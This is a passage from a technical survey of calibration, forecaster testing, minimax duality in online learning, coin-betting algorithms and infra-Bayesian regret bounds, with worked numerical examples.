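Foster and Vohra's exponent of 2/3 for the classical error remained the best known for more than two decades. Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered it by an unspecified amount and also proved the lower bound in the table. Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The practical gain is only about 5% at a million rounds, even ignoring constants. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a computationally efficient forecaster that improves on the 2/3 exponent.

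The upper bound of order √T on the smooth error dates from 2024, and Ji and Gu proved a matching lower bound. Fair coin tosses don't prove the lower bound, even though their total strays from its mean by about √T, because a forecaster can keep the smooth error far below √T by adjusting his forecasts slightly to make up for past errors.

Against Ji and Gu's nature, this shading adds to the forecaster's error. She tracks how far the total of the outcomes exceeds the total of the forecasts, and raises the chance of a 1 in proportion to this lead. Over 900 rounds, a lead of 4 gives a chance of 0.6. To reduce the lead, the forecaster must forecast above 0.6, and his forecasts then turn out too extreme. If he lets the lead reach 10, nature produces only 1s from then on, and the lead can never shrink. (She treats a deficit the same way, with 0s.) Either way, his expected error is at least about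 0.058√T.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without knowing anything about what he forecasts, which raises the question of how useful tests of forecasts are. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob, who announces a theory giving the probability of every future event. Alice wants a test that the true theory is likely to pass but that will expose Bob if he knows nothing. A test is manipulable if Bob can randomize his choice of theory so that he is likely to pass whatever happens.

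Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a test satisfying the first wish generally cannot satisfy the second. If an expert who knows the true process is likely to pass, so is an ignorant one who randomizes well. The minimax theorem again suggests the reason. If nature announced its process, Bob would pass by announcing the same one. He therefore has a mixed strategy that does as well when nature announces nothing. Vovk and Shafer reached a similar conclusion from the betting side. They showed that randomized forecasts can pass any given battery of statistical tests, a result summarized in the Rutgers–Royal Holloway group's *Working Papers*. In 2008 Eran Shmaya extended Sandroni's impossibility result to all prequential tests, which judge Bob only by the forecasts he made along the actual sequence.

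Suppose Alice offers Bob a contract that pays him a reward worth 1 to him for his theory and imposes a penalty worth 10 if her test rejects it. If the test rejects the true theory with probability 5%, an informed Bob expects to gain 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and signs. An ignorant Bob who can manipulate the test expects at least as much, so he signs too, and Alice cannot tell from his signature whether he is informed.

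Olszewski and Sandroni note that the result looks different to a forecaster, since someone who only wants calibrated forecasts now knows how to get them. They add that such forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities, and that they share with the truth only the properties the test examines. I don't think defenders of defensive forecasting need to deny this.

 Perdomo and Recht themselves write that calibrated predictions can be useless for making decisions.

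Other replies look for tests that Bob can't manipulate, and Olszewski and Sandroni construct one. Alice lists infinitely many sequences that together come arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. She marks off a neighbourhood around each, small enough that Bob's theory gives the neighbourhoods a negligible total probability, and repeats this with smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. She rejects the theory if the outcome falls inside the marked region every time, unless the outcome is one of the listed sequences. The true theory passes with probability 1, but every randomizing strategy is certain to fail on some sequences, and in a topological sense on most of them.

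This test requires Alice to see Bob's whole theory, including the forecasts he would have made after weather that never occurred. Shafer and Vovk's game deliberately leaves those forecasts out. Even with them, the test does not fully protect her, because for any finite list of processes, Bob can choose his theory so that he is unlikely to fail if nature uses one of them.

Alice can also assume limits on what nature may do. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. They find a prequential test that an informed expert is likely to pass and that an ignorant one can't be confident of passing. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a strong connection between the conditions under which Bayesian learning leads to accurate opinions and those under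 which a tester can expose a strategic expert. These results suggest that a test can certify knowledge only if Alice makes some assumption about nature or gets more information from Bob than his record.

Manipulation also depends on Bob knowing the test. Sceptic must reveal his order before Forecaster names a price, and he could still win if he kept it secret. A Sceptic with better information, like the bettor with the weather map, could also win, but calibration alone doesn't reveal who has better information. In an example of Dawid's, it rains every other day. One forecaster always says 50%, and the other always correctly says 0% or 100%. Both are calibrated, but after 100 days the first has a total log loss of 69.3 and the second has none. Alice can make this comparison without knowing what causes the weather, but she needs a better-informed forecaster to compare with Bob.

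## The worst case as a probability distribution: how regret bounds and betting strategies correspond

Sergiu Hart's proof that a forecaster can be calibrated first assumes that nature announces its probabilities, then uses the minimax theorem to remove this assumption. The same argument works for regret and betting. A guarantee that holds on every sequence of outcomes often equals an average over random sequences drawn from the distribution that is worst for the learner. Probability can therefore be used to calculate worst cases without assuming that the outcomes are random.

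### Letting nature commit first

Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, apply the exchange to games in which the loss is a convex function of the learner's action. Start with the last round. By the minimax theorem, the result under best play stays the same if nature announces a mixed move and the learner then replies. That result depends only on the first T − 1 rounds, so it can serve as the final score of a shorter game, and the same swap applies to its last round. After T swaps, nature has committed to a joint distribution P over all the outcomes. In each round, the learner knows the chances of the next outcome given the past, and she takes the action with the smallest expected loss. The best regret that any learner can guarantee is therefore

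V_T = max over P of E[ L₁ + … + L_T − min over a of (ℓ(a, y₁) + … + ℓ(a, y_T)) ],

where L_t is the smallest expected loss available in round t, given the earlier outcomes. The learner has regret even though she knows P, because her rival, the best fixed action, has the benefit of hindsight.

Suppose, for example, that the learner guesses 0s and 1s under squared error. If nature tosses a coin with bias p in every round, the learner guesses p and expects to lose p(1 − p) per round. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the observed frequency, which lowers the expected total loss by p(1 − p), so her expected regret is at most ¼. Nature can cause more regret if the outcomes depend on one another. Suppose it draws them from an urn that starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and after each draw it puts the ball back with another of the same mark. The learner's expected regret is then (1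 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T + 1))/6, which is 1.25 after 1,000 rounds and grows like (ln T)/6.

Abernethy and colleagues also interpret the formula geometrically. Let Φ(p) be the smallest expected loss when a 1 has probability p. Φ is a minimum of straight lines, so it is concave. In independent tosses the observed frequency scatters around p, and by Jensen's inequality the average of Φ at the observed frequency is at most Φ(p). The regret is T times the gap between the two. For squared error, Φ(p) = p(1 − p) is smooth, and a scatter of order 1/√T produces a gap of order 1/T. For a learner who predicts bits and loses 1 for each error, Φ(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This function has a corner at ½, where the same scatter produces a gap of order 1/√T, so her total regret grows like √T.

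In 2010, Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari applied the same duality to infinite panels of experts, where it can show that no useful guarantee exists. Suppose that each expert has a threshold between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" to any number at or above it and "no" to any number below it. Nature first asks about ½ and tosses a fair coin for the correct answer. If the answer is yes, it asks next about ¼, and if the answer is no, about ¾, and it keeps halving the interval in this way. The learner errs half the time on average, but some threshold fits every answer, so her expected regret is T/2. If nature instead drew the numbers independently from a fixed distribution, rather than choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, she could keep her regret to order √T.

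### Cover's theorem

With two constant experts, always 0 and always 1, the worst distribution is again a fair coin, and every learner makes T/2 mistakes against it on average. If H is the number of heads, the better expert makes T/2 − |H − T/2| mistakes, so the learner's expected regret is the mean of |H − T/2|. For T = 100 this is 3.98, so no learner can guarantee a lower regret.

Suppose φ assigns each of the 2^T possible binary sequences a target for the learner's expected number of errors. Thomas Cover proved in 1966 that if φ averages T/2 over all the sequences, and changing one bit of a sequence never changes φ by more than 1, then some randomized learner meets the target exactly on every sequence.

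The proof gives the learner's rule. Before each round, let A(1) be the average of φ over all the ways the run could end if the next bit is 1, and let A(0) be the same average if it is 0. The difference d = A(1) − A(0) lies between −1 and 1, so the learner can predict 1 with probability (1 − d)/2. She errs with probability ½ + d/2 if the bit is 1 and ½ − d/2 if it is 0. Either way, this is ½ plus the change that the bit makes to the average of φ. Summed over all T rounds, her expected errors equal T/2 plus the final φ minus its starting average. That starting average is T/2, so her expected errors equal the final φ.

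To get a regret bound for 100 rounds, let φ be the better expert's error count plus 3.98. Flipping one bit changes the better expert's error count by at most 1, so the theorem applies, and the learner's regret is 3.98 on every sequence, including 100 ones in a row. The bound for exponential weights with two experts is 5.89. As the number of rounds T grows, the two figures approach 0.40√T and 0.59√T.

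In this case, a learner following Cover's rule assumes that fair coins will decide all the bits after the next one, and predicts 1 with the probability that most of the other 99 bits will be 1s. Suppose 28 of the first 50 bits were 1s. Cover's learner and exponential weights at its usual learning rate then both predict 1 with a probability of about 80%. If the 1s have the same lead of six after 94 rounds, exponential weights still gives 1 a probability of about 80%, but Cover's learner predicts 1 with certainty, because the five bits after the next one cannot overturn the majority.

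### A prior over nature's moves

A learner who imagines nature's remaining moves can be called an unusual kind of Bayesian. Cover's learner has a prior over what nature will do, whereas the Bayes mixture of the experts' forecasts starts from a prior over the experts. *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) turns Cover's idea into a general method. In each round the learner simulates the rest of the run from her prior, including the current round, which Cover's rule leaves out. She adds the simulated rewards to the rewards so far and plays the action with the highest total. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling, because she plays each action with the probability that it will prove to be the best.

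Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan found in 2016 that this is the exactly optimal strategy in a game with three experts in which later rounds count for less. The right prior there is nature's own best strategy, a least favourable prior in Wald's sense. This prior is hard to compute in larger games because nature's moves depend on one another across rounds. Terenin and Negrea ask whether a simpler prior is good enough.

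The learner's regret on any sequence is the sum of the regret she expected under her prior and an excess, which may be negative, that comes from nature not following the prior. For Cover's learner the two parts are 3.98 and 0. The prior is chosen so that, whatever has happened, every action has the same expected reward in the next round. The learner's choices then make no difference to her expected regret, so no algorithm can guarantee less regret than this. If the excess is of the same order, her regret has the best possible rate. With N experts and a prior under which their rewards are independent fair coin flips, both parts are of order √(T ln N), so the method matches the rate of exponential weights without a learning rate to tune.

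The method also works when the actions are all the points between 0 and 1 and the reward changes smoothly from point to point. If no reward exceeds β in size and no slope exceeds λ, the regret is of order β√(T ln(1 + λ)). The limit on the slope matters because the threshold experts, whose answers jump, allow no such guarantee. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over random smooth functions, and the learner only has to draw a function and find its highest point, as practitioners of Bayesian optimization already do. Terenin and Negrea call this a first step, since someone must still prove that the excess is small for each new class of actions.

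### The same price from two sides

The exchange also explains why betting and probability usually give the same answers. In a December 2025 preprint, Frongillo sets up a game in which a bettor chooses a strategy, nature chooses the outcomes, and nature's score is a payoff X minus the bettor's winnings.

If the bettor commits first, nature's best score is the betting price of X, the least starting capital that lets the bettor guarantee ending with at least X. When X is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, this price is the event's upper probability. If nature commits first, it chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes. If some bet has a positive expected profit under that distribution, the bettor can scale up the bet and push nature's score down without limit. Nature therefore chooses only among distributions under which no available bet is profitable in expectation, and its best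 score is the probabilistic price, the largest expected value of X among them. The betting price is never below the probabilistic price, and the two are equal exactly when the order of commitment makes no difference.

In the problem of the interrupted game, Pascal's plan for turning 16 pistoles into Paul's prize is the bettor's optimal strategy when he commits first, and Fermat's four equally likely cases are nature's optimal distribution when it commits first. If the players are instead level with two rounds to go and a tie splits the 64 pistoles, Fermat's distribution stays the same, but Pascal's plan starts with 32 pistoles and stakes 16 on Paul in each round. A strategy therefore contains information that the distribution does not. Likewise, every event of probability zero has the same price, but a bettor needs a different plan to profit from each.

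Regret fits into the same game. If the rewards of the learner's actions replace the bets, and X is the total reward of the best fixed action, then the least starting capital needed to reach X is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee. In 100 rounds of bit prediction, a learner who starts with 3.98 points and follows Cover's rule always ends with the better expert's score, in expectation over her own randomness. Frongillo points out that the potential functions Rakhlin and colleagues use to derive algorithms are the capital of a bettor in this game. Unlike a bettor, a learner cannot multiply an action by ten, so Nature can choose a distribution that gives her a high expected reward, as long as it gives the benchmark more.

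### Switching partway

A bettor's prices depend on every distribution under which he has no expected profit, and this set can be larger than the one being tested. Suppose a forecast puts each day's chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.6, with rain tickets priced at 0.6 and dry tickets at 0.8. What is the price of the event that the first day is wet and the second is dry?

If the chance of rain is the same on both days, the probability of rain followed by a dry day is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. But a bettor who starts with 0.25 cannot guarantee that he will have 1 if this happens. He needs 0.48, which buys 0.8 rain tickets on the first day and, if it rains, one dry ticket on the second. The event also has probability 0.48 when the chance of rain is 0.6 on the first day and 0.2 on the second. No bet on offer has a positive expected profit under that distribution, so the bettor has to allow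 for it.

The two prices therefore agree on a set of distributions only if the set contains every distribution that switches from one member to another partway through the run, at a moment that may depend on the past. This is why no menu of daily bets can describe a fixed but unknown probability, the usual case in Wald's theory. When duality holds, a version of Ville's theorem applies to the whole set. If an event has probability at most ε under every member, a single betting strategy multiplies the bettor's money by nearly 1/ε whenever the event happens.

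### What Frongillo proves

Frongillo's main theorem equates the betting price of a payoff with its largest expected value over the distributions that leave the bettor no expected profit in any round. It covers any finite number of rounds and every bounded payoff that satisfies a mild technical condition, and the outcomes may be any real numbers. In each round the bettor may combine finitely many basic bets, each with a limited loss, and every outcome must have positive probability under some distribution that makes the bets unprofitable.

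The proof extends the argument of Abernethy and colleagues. It establishes the equality for the last round, treats the resulting price as the payoff of a game one round shorter, and repeats this step back to the first round. This price, as a function of the earlier outcomes, may be too irregular for the usual definition of an expected value, so Frongillo needs a wider class of functions to complete the proof.

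The theorem converts known results about probability into results about betting. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that the total of 100 outcomes between −1 and 1, each with mean zero given the past, reaches 30 with probability at most e^(−4.5), or 0.011. A bettor who can buy each outcome at a price of zero can therefore turn about 0.011 into 1 whenever the total reaches 30. Shafer and Vovk had already given a strategy for this case. For the corresponding inequality for random matrices, the theorem shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one.

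The two prices can differ, even in a single round. Suppose the outcome y is any number from 0 to 1, and the bettor may take any number of free tickets that each pay y. The only distribution under which he does not expect to profit is the one that makes y certainly 0, so the probabilistic price of the event "y is greater than 0" is zero. But to guarantee that he ends with 1 if that event happens, he must start with 1, because y may be too small for his tickets to make up any shortfall, however many he holds. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every outcome have positive probability under some permitted distribution.

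Limit theorems need more care. For any fixed number of rounds, some distribution in a large set may still be far from the bell curve of the central limit theorem, so Frongillo converts a version with explicit error bounds. His theorem also does not cover the law of large numbers, which he uses to introduce the theory, because that law concerns infinitely many rounds. Shafer and Vovk have a duality theorem for infinite games, but it requires a finite number of possible outcomes in each round. Frongillo conjectures that a more general one holds.

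He marks the preprint as work in progress in which mistakes are likely, and one of his introductory examples, the interrupted game with a split prize, does seem to contain one. He has the bettor place no bet in the first round, which would leave the bettor with three quarters or one quarter of the prize, never the right share. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

### Coin betting

A bettor who stakes 20% of his capital on heads at every coin toss, at even odds, does well if 60% of the tosses are heads. A bettor who doesn't know the best fixed percentage in advance wants to do nearly as well as if he had used it. The logarithm of his capital is a sum with one term for each toss, so choosing the stake becomes an online learning problem. His regret is the logarithm of the capital that the best fixed percentage would have earned, minus the logarithm of his own.

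Ville's strategy, which divides the excess of heads by the number of tosses plus two, does fairly well. Its regret is 2.1 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, but 4.6 after 100 heads. Dividing by the number of tosses plus one instead gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, whose regret is 2.5 after 60 heads and 2.9 after 100. After T tosses, its regret is never more than ½ ln T + ln 2.

No strategy can do much better, as a fair coin again shows. With fair tosses, every bettor's expected final capital equals his starting capital of 1. Someone who could pick the best percentage after seeing all 100 tosses would have an expected capital of about 13.2. So on at least one sequence, the hindsight capital is at least 13.2 times the bettor's, which is a regret of at least 2.58. For long runs, this lower bound also grows like ½ ln T. Not knowing the best percentage therefore lowers log capital by about ½ ln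 T, whether or not the coin is fair.

Frongillo uses this reduction to derive the law of large numbers from an online learning algorithm. If the average outcome does not converge to the price, betting some fixed percentage of the capital makes it grow exponentially along the way. A learner whose regret against the fixed percentages grows more slowly than T then also grows its capital exponentially. He adds that a learner whose regret grows in proportion to T may still get rich, so a regret bound can be stronger than the law of large numbers requires.

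In 2016, Francesco Orabona and Dávid Pál did the reverse, building learning algorithms from betting strategies. In each of T rounds, a learner picks any number w, nature picks a sign c, +1 or −1, and she earns w × c. Playing the same number u throughout would earn uS, where S is the sum of the signs. The learner sets aside one unit of capital and bets w as a Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor would. Her final capital is at least F(S) = e^(S²/2T)/(2√T), so her regret against u is at most 1 + uS − F(S). For any S, this is at most 1 plus the largest value of us − F(s) over all s.

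| Fixed number u | Betting algorithm, 100 rounds | Gradient descent with its rate set for u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 329 | 505 |

Gradient descent, the standard method, updates w after each round using a fixed step size. Its guarantee is worse when the user's guess at the scale of u is far off. The betting algorithm has no step size to set.

### Regret inequalities as tail bounds

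A lower bound on a bettor's capital that holds for every sequence also limits how far a random sum is likely to stray. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the coin is fair. Since the capital is at least F(S), the probability is at least 95% that |S| stays below √(2T ln(40√T)) after every number of tosses T. At 100 tosses this limit is 34.6, so there should be between 33 and 67 heads. The usual Hoeffding bound gives a narrower range, 37 to 63, but it holds only for a number of tosses fixed in advance.

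In *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (2017), Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the connection runs in both directions. The simplest case has a learner who picks a number w between −1 and 1 in each round, after which nature picks y in the same range and she earns w × y. The best fixed number is +1 or −1, and it earns |y₁ + … + y_T|. Gradient descent guarantees a regret of at most √T, so on every sequence

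|y₁ + … + y_T| ≤ √T + (w₁y₁ + … + w_T y_T).

Now suppose the outcomes are random, with mean zero given the past. The last bracket is then the winnings of a gambler who stakes at most 1 per round in a fair game, and by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality it exceeds u with probability at most e^(−u²/2T). The sum of the outcomes therefore exceeds √T + u in absolute value with at most this probability, whether or not anyone runs the algorithm, which is used only in the proof.

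For the converse, suppose nature first commits to a distribution, and let m_t be the mean of y_t given the past. The learner stakes +1 or −1 to match the sign of m_t and expects to earn |m_t|. Her expected regret is therefore the expected value of |y₁ + … + y_T| − (|m₁| + … + |m_T|), which is at most the expected absolute value of the sum of the differences y_t − m_t. These differences have mean zero given the past and variance at most 1, so this bound is at most √T. By minimax duality, some learner guarantees regret of at most √T on every sequence, though the argument doesn't construct an algorithm that does so.

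Both directions are easy here, and gradient descent was already available. The equivalence is more useful for studying many random sums at once, such as the errors of thousands of estimates made from the same data. A regret bound for the matching learning problem gives a tail bound for the largest sum, and a bound on the average size of the largest sum gives a regret bound.

### Calibration and regret as two kinds of bet

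*Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) uses a betting game to connect the two main ways of judging forecasts. The players move in the same order as in Shafer and Vovk's game, but after the forecaster announces a probability P, the gambler may choose any bet whose expected profit under P is zero or less.

One such bet pays y − P, where the outcome y is 0 or 1. Placing it on a chosen group of days tests whether the forecasts for that group are calibrated. Another bet pays the forecaster's squared error minus that of an expert who forecast e, and over many days its winnings are the forecaster's regret against the expert. This regret bet pays

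(y − P)² − (y − e)² = 2(e − P)(y − P) − (e − P)².

This bet is a multiple of the calibration bet minus a small charge. With P = 0.5 and e = 0.6, it pays 0.09 if the event happens and −0.11 if it does not. Five such bets pay 0.45 and −0.55, against 0.5 and −0.5 for the calibration bet. With e = 0.51 the gambler needs fifty bets, but they pay 0.495 and −0.505. He can come as close to the calibration bet as he likes by choosing an expert closer to the forecaster and multiplying the bet to compensate.

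To test a group of days, the gambler needs an expert who copies the forecaster on all other days and shifts the forecast slightly within the group. Suppose it rains on 40 of the 100 days for which the forecaster said 30%. An expert who says 40% on those days has a total squared error of 24, compared with the forecaster's 25, so a calibration gap of ten wet days gives a regret of 1. Derr and Williamson prove that the calibration and regret criteria are equivalent, up to approximation, for every forecast quantity that both kinds of test can handle. The proof does not generally show which expert corresponds to which group. In the rain example, the gambler has to know that the forecasts are too low before he can choose an expert who improves on them.

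The equivalence concerns how to judge forecasts, and Derr and Williamson offer no algorithm for making them. They also use their game to define randomness without assuming that a probability distribution produced the data. A sequence of outcomes is random relative to a set of forecasts if the gambler cannot profit from the bets available to him. The forecasts are then good for the outcomes exactly when the outcomes are random relative to the forecasts.

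## Infra-Bayesian regret: competing with the worst case of a partly known world

Online learning compares a learner with the best of a panel of experts. Infra-Bayesian theory compares her with what she could have guaranteed if she had known some true fact about the world from the start. The fact can be partial, such as "if I leave my umbrella at home, the chance of rain is at most 30%". This doesn't tell her which days will be wet, and nature may do anything the limit allows.

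### The setting

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a learner who makes the same kind of decision T times. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action a, at random if she likes.
2. Nature chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, knowing a and everything that happened in earlier rounds.
3. Chance draws an outcome o from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
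4. The learner receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. She knows the function r in advance.

A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. M is true if, after every possible history, the distribution nature chooses in reply to a lies in M(a). Nature may choose a different distribution each time. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, and her guarantee depends on at least one of them being true. This realizability assumption is weaker than requiring the class to contain the exact distribution.

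Randomizing no longer hides the learner's choice from nature, because nature responds to the action itself. In online learning, a learner who predicts bits by tossing a coin errs half the time on average. Here, if the credal sets contain every distribution, nature can produce the opposite bit every time.

Write f_M(a) for the lower expectation of the reward from action a over the set M(a). The maximin value V_M is the largest f_M(a) over all actions. The maximin regret against M is

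REG(M) = max over nature's strategies consistent with M of ( T·V_M − E[r(a₁, o₁) + … + r(a_T, o_T)] ).

The walker with the umbrella can illustrate these definitions. Each hypothesis below puts the same limits on the chance of rain whether or not she carries the umbrella.

| Hypothesis about the chance of rain | Carry | Leave | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
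| At most 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| At most 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At most 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exactly 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Over 1,000 days, a walker who always carries the umbrella has no regret against the first two hypotheses, 100 against the third and 200 against the fourth. The fourth allows only one distribution, and regret against it is the regret statisticians already use for bandits whose arms have fixed distributions. The first allows everything, so the walker has no regret against it even if it never rains.

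*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) does not use the best action in hindsight as its benchmark, because nature chooses an outcome only for the action the learner took, so there is no record of what another action would have earned. Appel and Kosoy add that minimizing hindsight regret can be hopeless when a round consists of several steps. They cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues (2021) showing that in some of these problems, regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kosoy acknowledges that maximin regret is a weaker standard, and presents this as the trade-off for a weaker assumption about the world.

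### Several hypotheses can be true at once

If the chance of rain is 0.25 every day, all five hypotheses in the table are true. Credal sets can overlap or contain one another, whereas precise hypotheses that assign different distributions to the same action exclude one another.

The learner is then measured against the true hypothesis with the highest maximin value. Regret against M is the maximum over everything nature could do under M, so if M is true, a bound on it covers what nature actually does. Suppose a learner has a regret of at most 30 against each of the first four hypotheses over 1,000 days. All four are true, so she expects to earn at least 470, 470, 570 and 670, and the guarantee of 670 implies the others. She doesn't need to know that rain is rarer than the hypotheses require, or that nature isn't hostile.

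The guarantee does not combine hypotheses, however. Suppose leaving the umbrella at home earns 1 on a dry day, 0.5 in drizzle and 0 in a storm, while carrying it earns 0.5 in any weather. Under one hypothesis, each day is dry with probability at least 0.5, so leaving it earns at least 0.5 on average. Under another, the chance of a storm is at most 0.2, so leaving it earns at least 0.4. A learner who always carries the umbrella therefore has no regret against either hypothesis. But if both are true, leaving it earns at least 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The guarantee holds her to 0.65 only if her class includes a third hypothesis that combines both conditions.

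### From incomplete models to robust bandits

Kosoy first developed partial hypotheses for forecasting. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) begins with the two usual kinds of guarantee. The Bayesian guarantee is that if the observations come from a distribution in the forecaster's class, her forecasts converge to the right ones and are then reliable arbitrarily far ahead. This requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster, since she always needs more computation than any single model in her class. The regret guarantees of online learning hold for every sequence but usually cover only short-term forecasts.

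An incomplete model falls between the two and is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Kosoy's main example is a sequence of bits that come in pairs, where the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The first bits may follow any pattern, however complicated. The incomplete model contains every distribution under which the repetition always holds. A good forecaster should learn the repetition without having to learn the pattern of the first bits.

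Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true. In the example, the probability she gives to a repetition tends to 1, for the next pair and for any fixed number of pairs ahead. This holds whichever distribution in the model nature chooses, even if nature chooses in response to her forecasts. The convergence is weaker than a Bayesian's because the distance between forecast and model gives less weight to the remote future. In effect, the forecaster must decide beforehand how far ahead her forecasts need to be reliable.

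The proof uses a betting market, much like defensive forecasting. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are sure to profit in the long run if the model is true and the forecasts stay away from it. The forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers together make no net profit, so no single gambler can win without limit. The forecasts therefore cannot stay away from a true model.

Incomplete models can also describe a faulty instrument. If a sensor replaces its reading 30% of the time with one of three values chosen uniformly at random, each value has probability at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is measuring. This bound is a true incomplete model, and the forecaster can learn it without modeling the underlying process.

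This theory covers only forecasting. In 2020 Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy extended it to learners who act. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains why artificial intelligence needs such a theory. An AI system's environment is the whole world, which contains the system itself and may contain others more complex than it, so no hypothesis the system can compute will describe the world exactly. They hoped to guarantee good behaviour from the weaker assumption that the world has some simple properties a learner can exploit. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described the theory to Filan (2021) as a way to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error.

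Learners who act also have to revise their plans partway through, and credal sets alone turned out to be insufficient for this. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, a person sees the toss of a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In the first, she earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, she earns 0.5 whatever she says if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, she earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

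When the coin lands tails, she should say "tails", which helps in the first world and makes no difference in the second. If it lands heads, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so after the toss the worst cases are equal. Before the toss, a plan to say "heads" on heads has an expected reward of 1 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, while a plan to say "tails" has 0.5 and 0.75, so its worst case is better. To choose "tails" after seeing heads, she has to remember the reward she would have received in each world if the coin had landed tails. The 2020 theory therefore adds this information to each distribution. The 2025 setting doesn't require it, because a complete plan for an episode like this can be treated as a single action.

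Regret bounds came later, with Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which defined maximin regret for a bandit whose arms each have an unknown credal set. A journal published a shorter version under the same title in 2025. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post introducing the thesis, Kosoy says she avoided the term "infra-Bayesian" in the title because a bound for the worst hypothesis in the class is not Bayesian in any interesting sense. Appel and Kosoy later called the same setting "robust linear bandits", and their announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, uses "robust" and "infra-Bayesian" as synonyms.

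One of Kosoy's examples shows how a partial hypothesis can help. Residents of a town drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably and may depend on the traffic lights. Each day a planner sets the lights to keep waiting times short. Suppose the residents fill 80% of one road's capacity, and the average wait is 30 seconds on the beach road and 50 on the cinema road. In the worst case everyone goes to the cinema, and the total wait is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units. If the planner can make both waits 40 seconds, the worst-case total falls to 32 units. To weigh this against delays to cross traffic, she needs to learn how many people drive in each direction, but she doesn't need to predict who will choose the beach.

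### Learnability

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some learner can make its regret per round negligible over a long enough run, whichever hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy require that the largest regret over the class grow no faster than T^p for some p below 1.

Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) as an introduction instead of their own sequence. Gelb uses a more general kind of hypothesis, which gives a credal set over entire histories for each policy the learner might follow, so what happens in one round can depend on earlier rounds. Gelb discounts rewards by a factor γ per round and scales the total so that it behaves like an average. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 for every hypothesis in the class.

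This definition is less demanding because it sets no rate. A regret of T/ln T would satisfy the analogous condition for T rounds, since the regret per round goes to 0. But it eventually exceeds T^p for every p below 1, and the regret per round is still about 0.07 after a million rounds. Gelb's definition also lets a learner take longer to learn some hypotheses than others, which makes it suitable for infinite classes. A countable class is learnable in this sense whenever all its finite subsets are, because the learner can consider more hypotheses as her horizon grows.

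If there are finitely many actions and the world has no memory, every class is learnable. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) outlines a proof. The learner plays the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis has a maximin value of 0.7, which action *a* guarantees. Nature can't hold *a*'s average reward much below 0.7 for long, so the learner prefers another action only while its average is at least about 0.7. If nature then makes that action worse, its average falls and she leaves it. Each action's average was about 0.7 or higher when she last preferred it, and her experiments are rare, so her overall average is also about 0.7 or higher.

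When outcomes can depend on earlier moves, some classes of hypotheses are not learnable, for example when a certain first move is permanently ruinous under one hypothesis and every other first move is permanently ruinous under another.

Gelb also lets the learner use a prior. The learner can give each hypothesis a weight and choose the policy with the smallest weighted average of worst-case losses, which Gelb calls infra-Bayes optimal. If the class is countable and learnable and every weight is positive, such policies learn the class. This is because some family of policies makes the weighted average regret go to 0, and the optimal policies do at least as well. The regret against a single hypothesis is at most that average divided by the hypothesis's weight, so it also goes to 0. For example, if the average is 0.001 per round and the weight is 0.02, the regret against that hypothesis is at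 most 0.05 per round.

### How much the guarantee excludes

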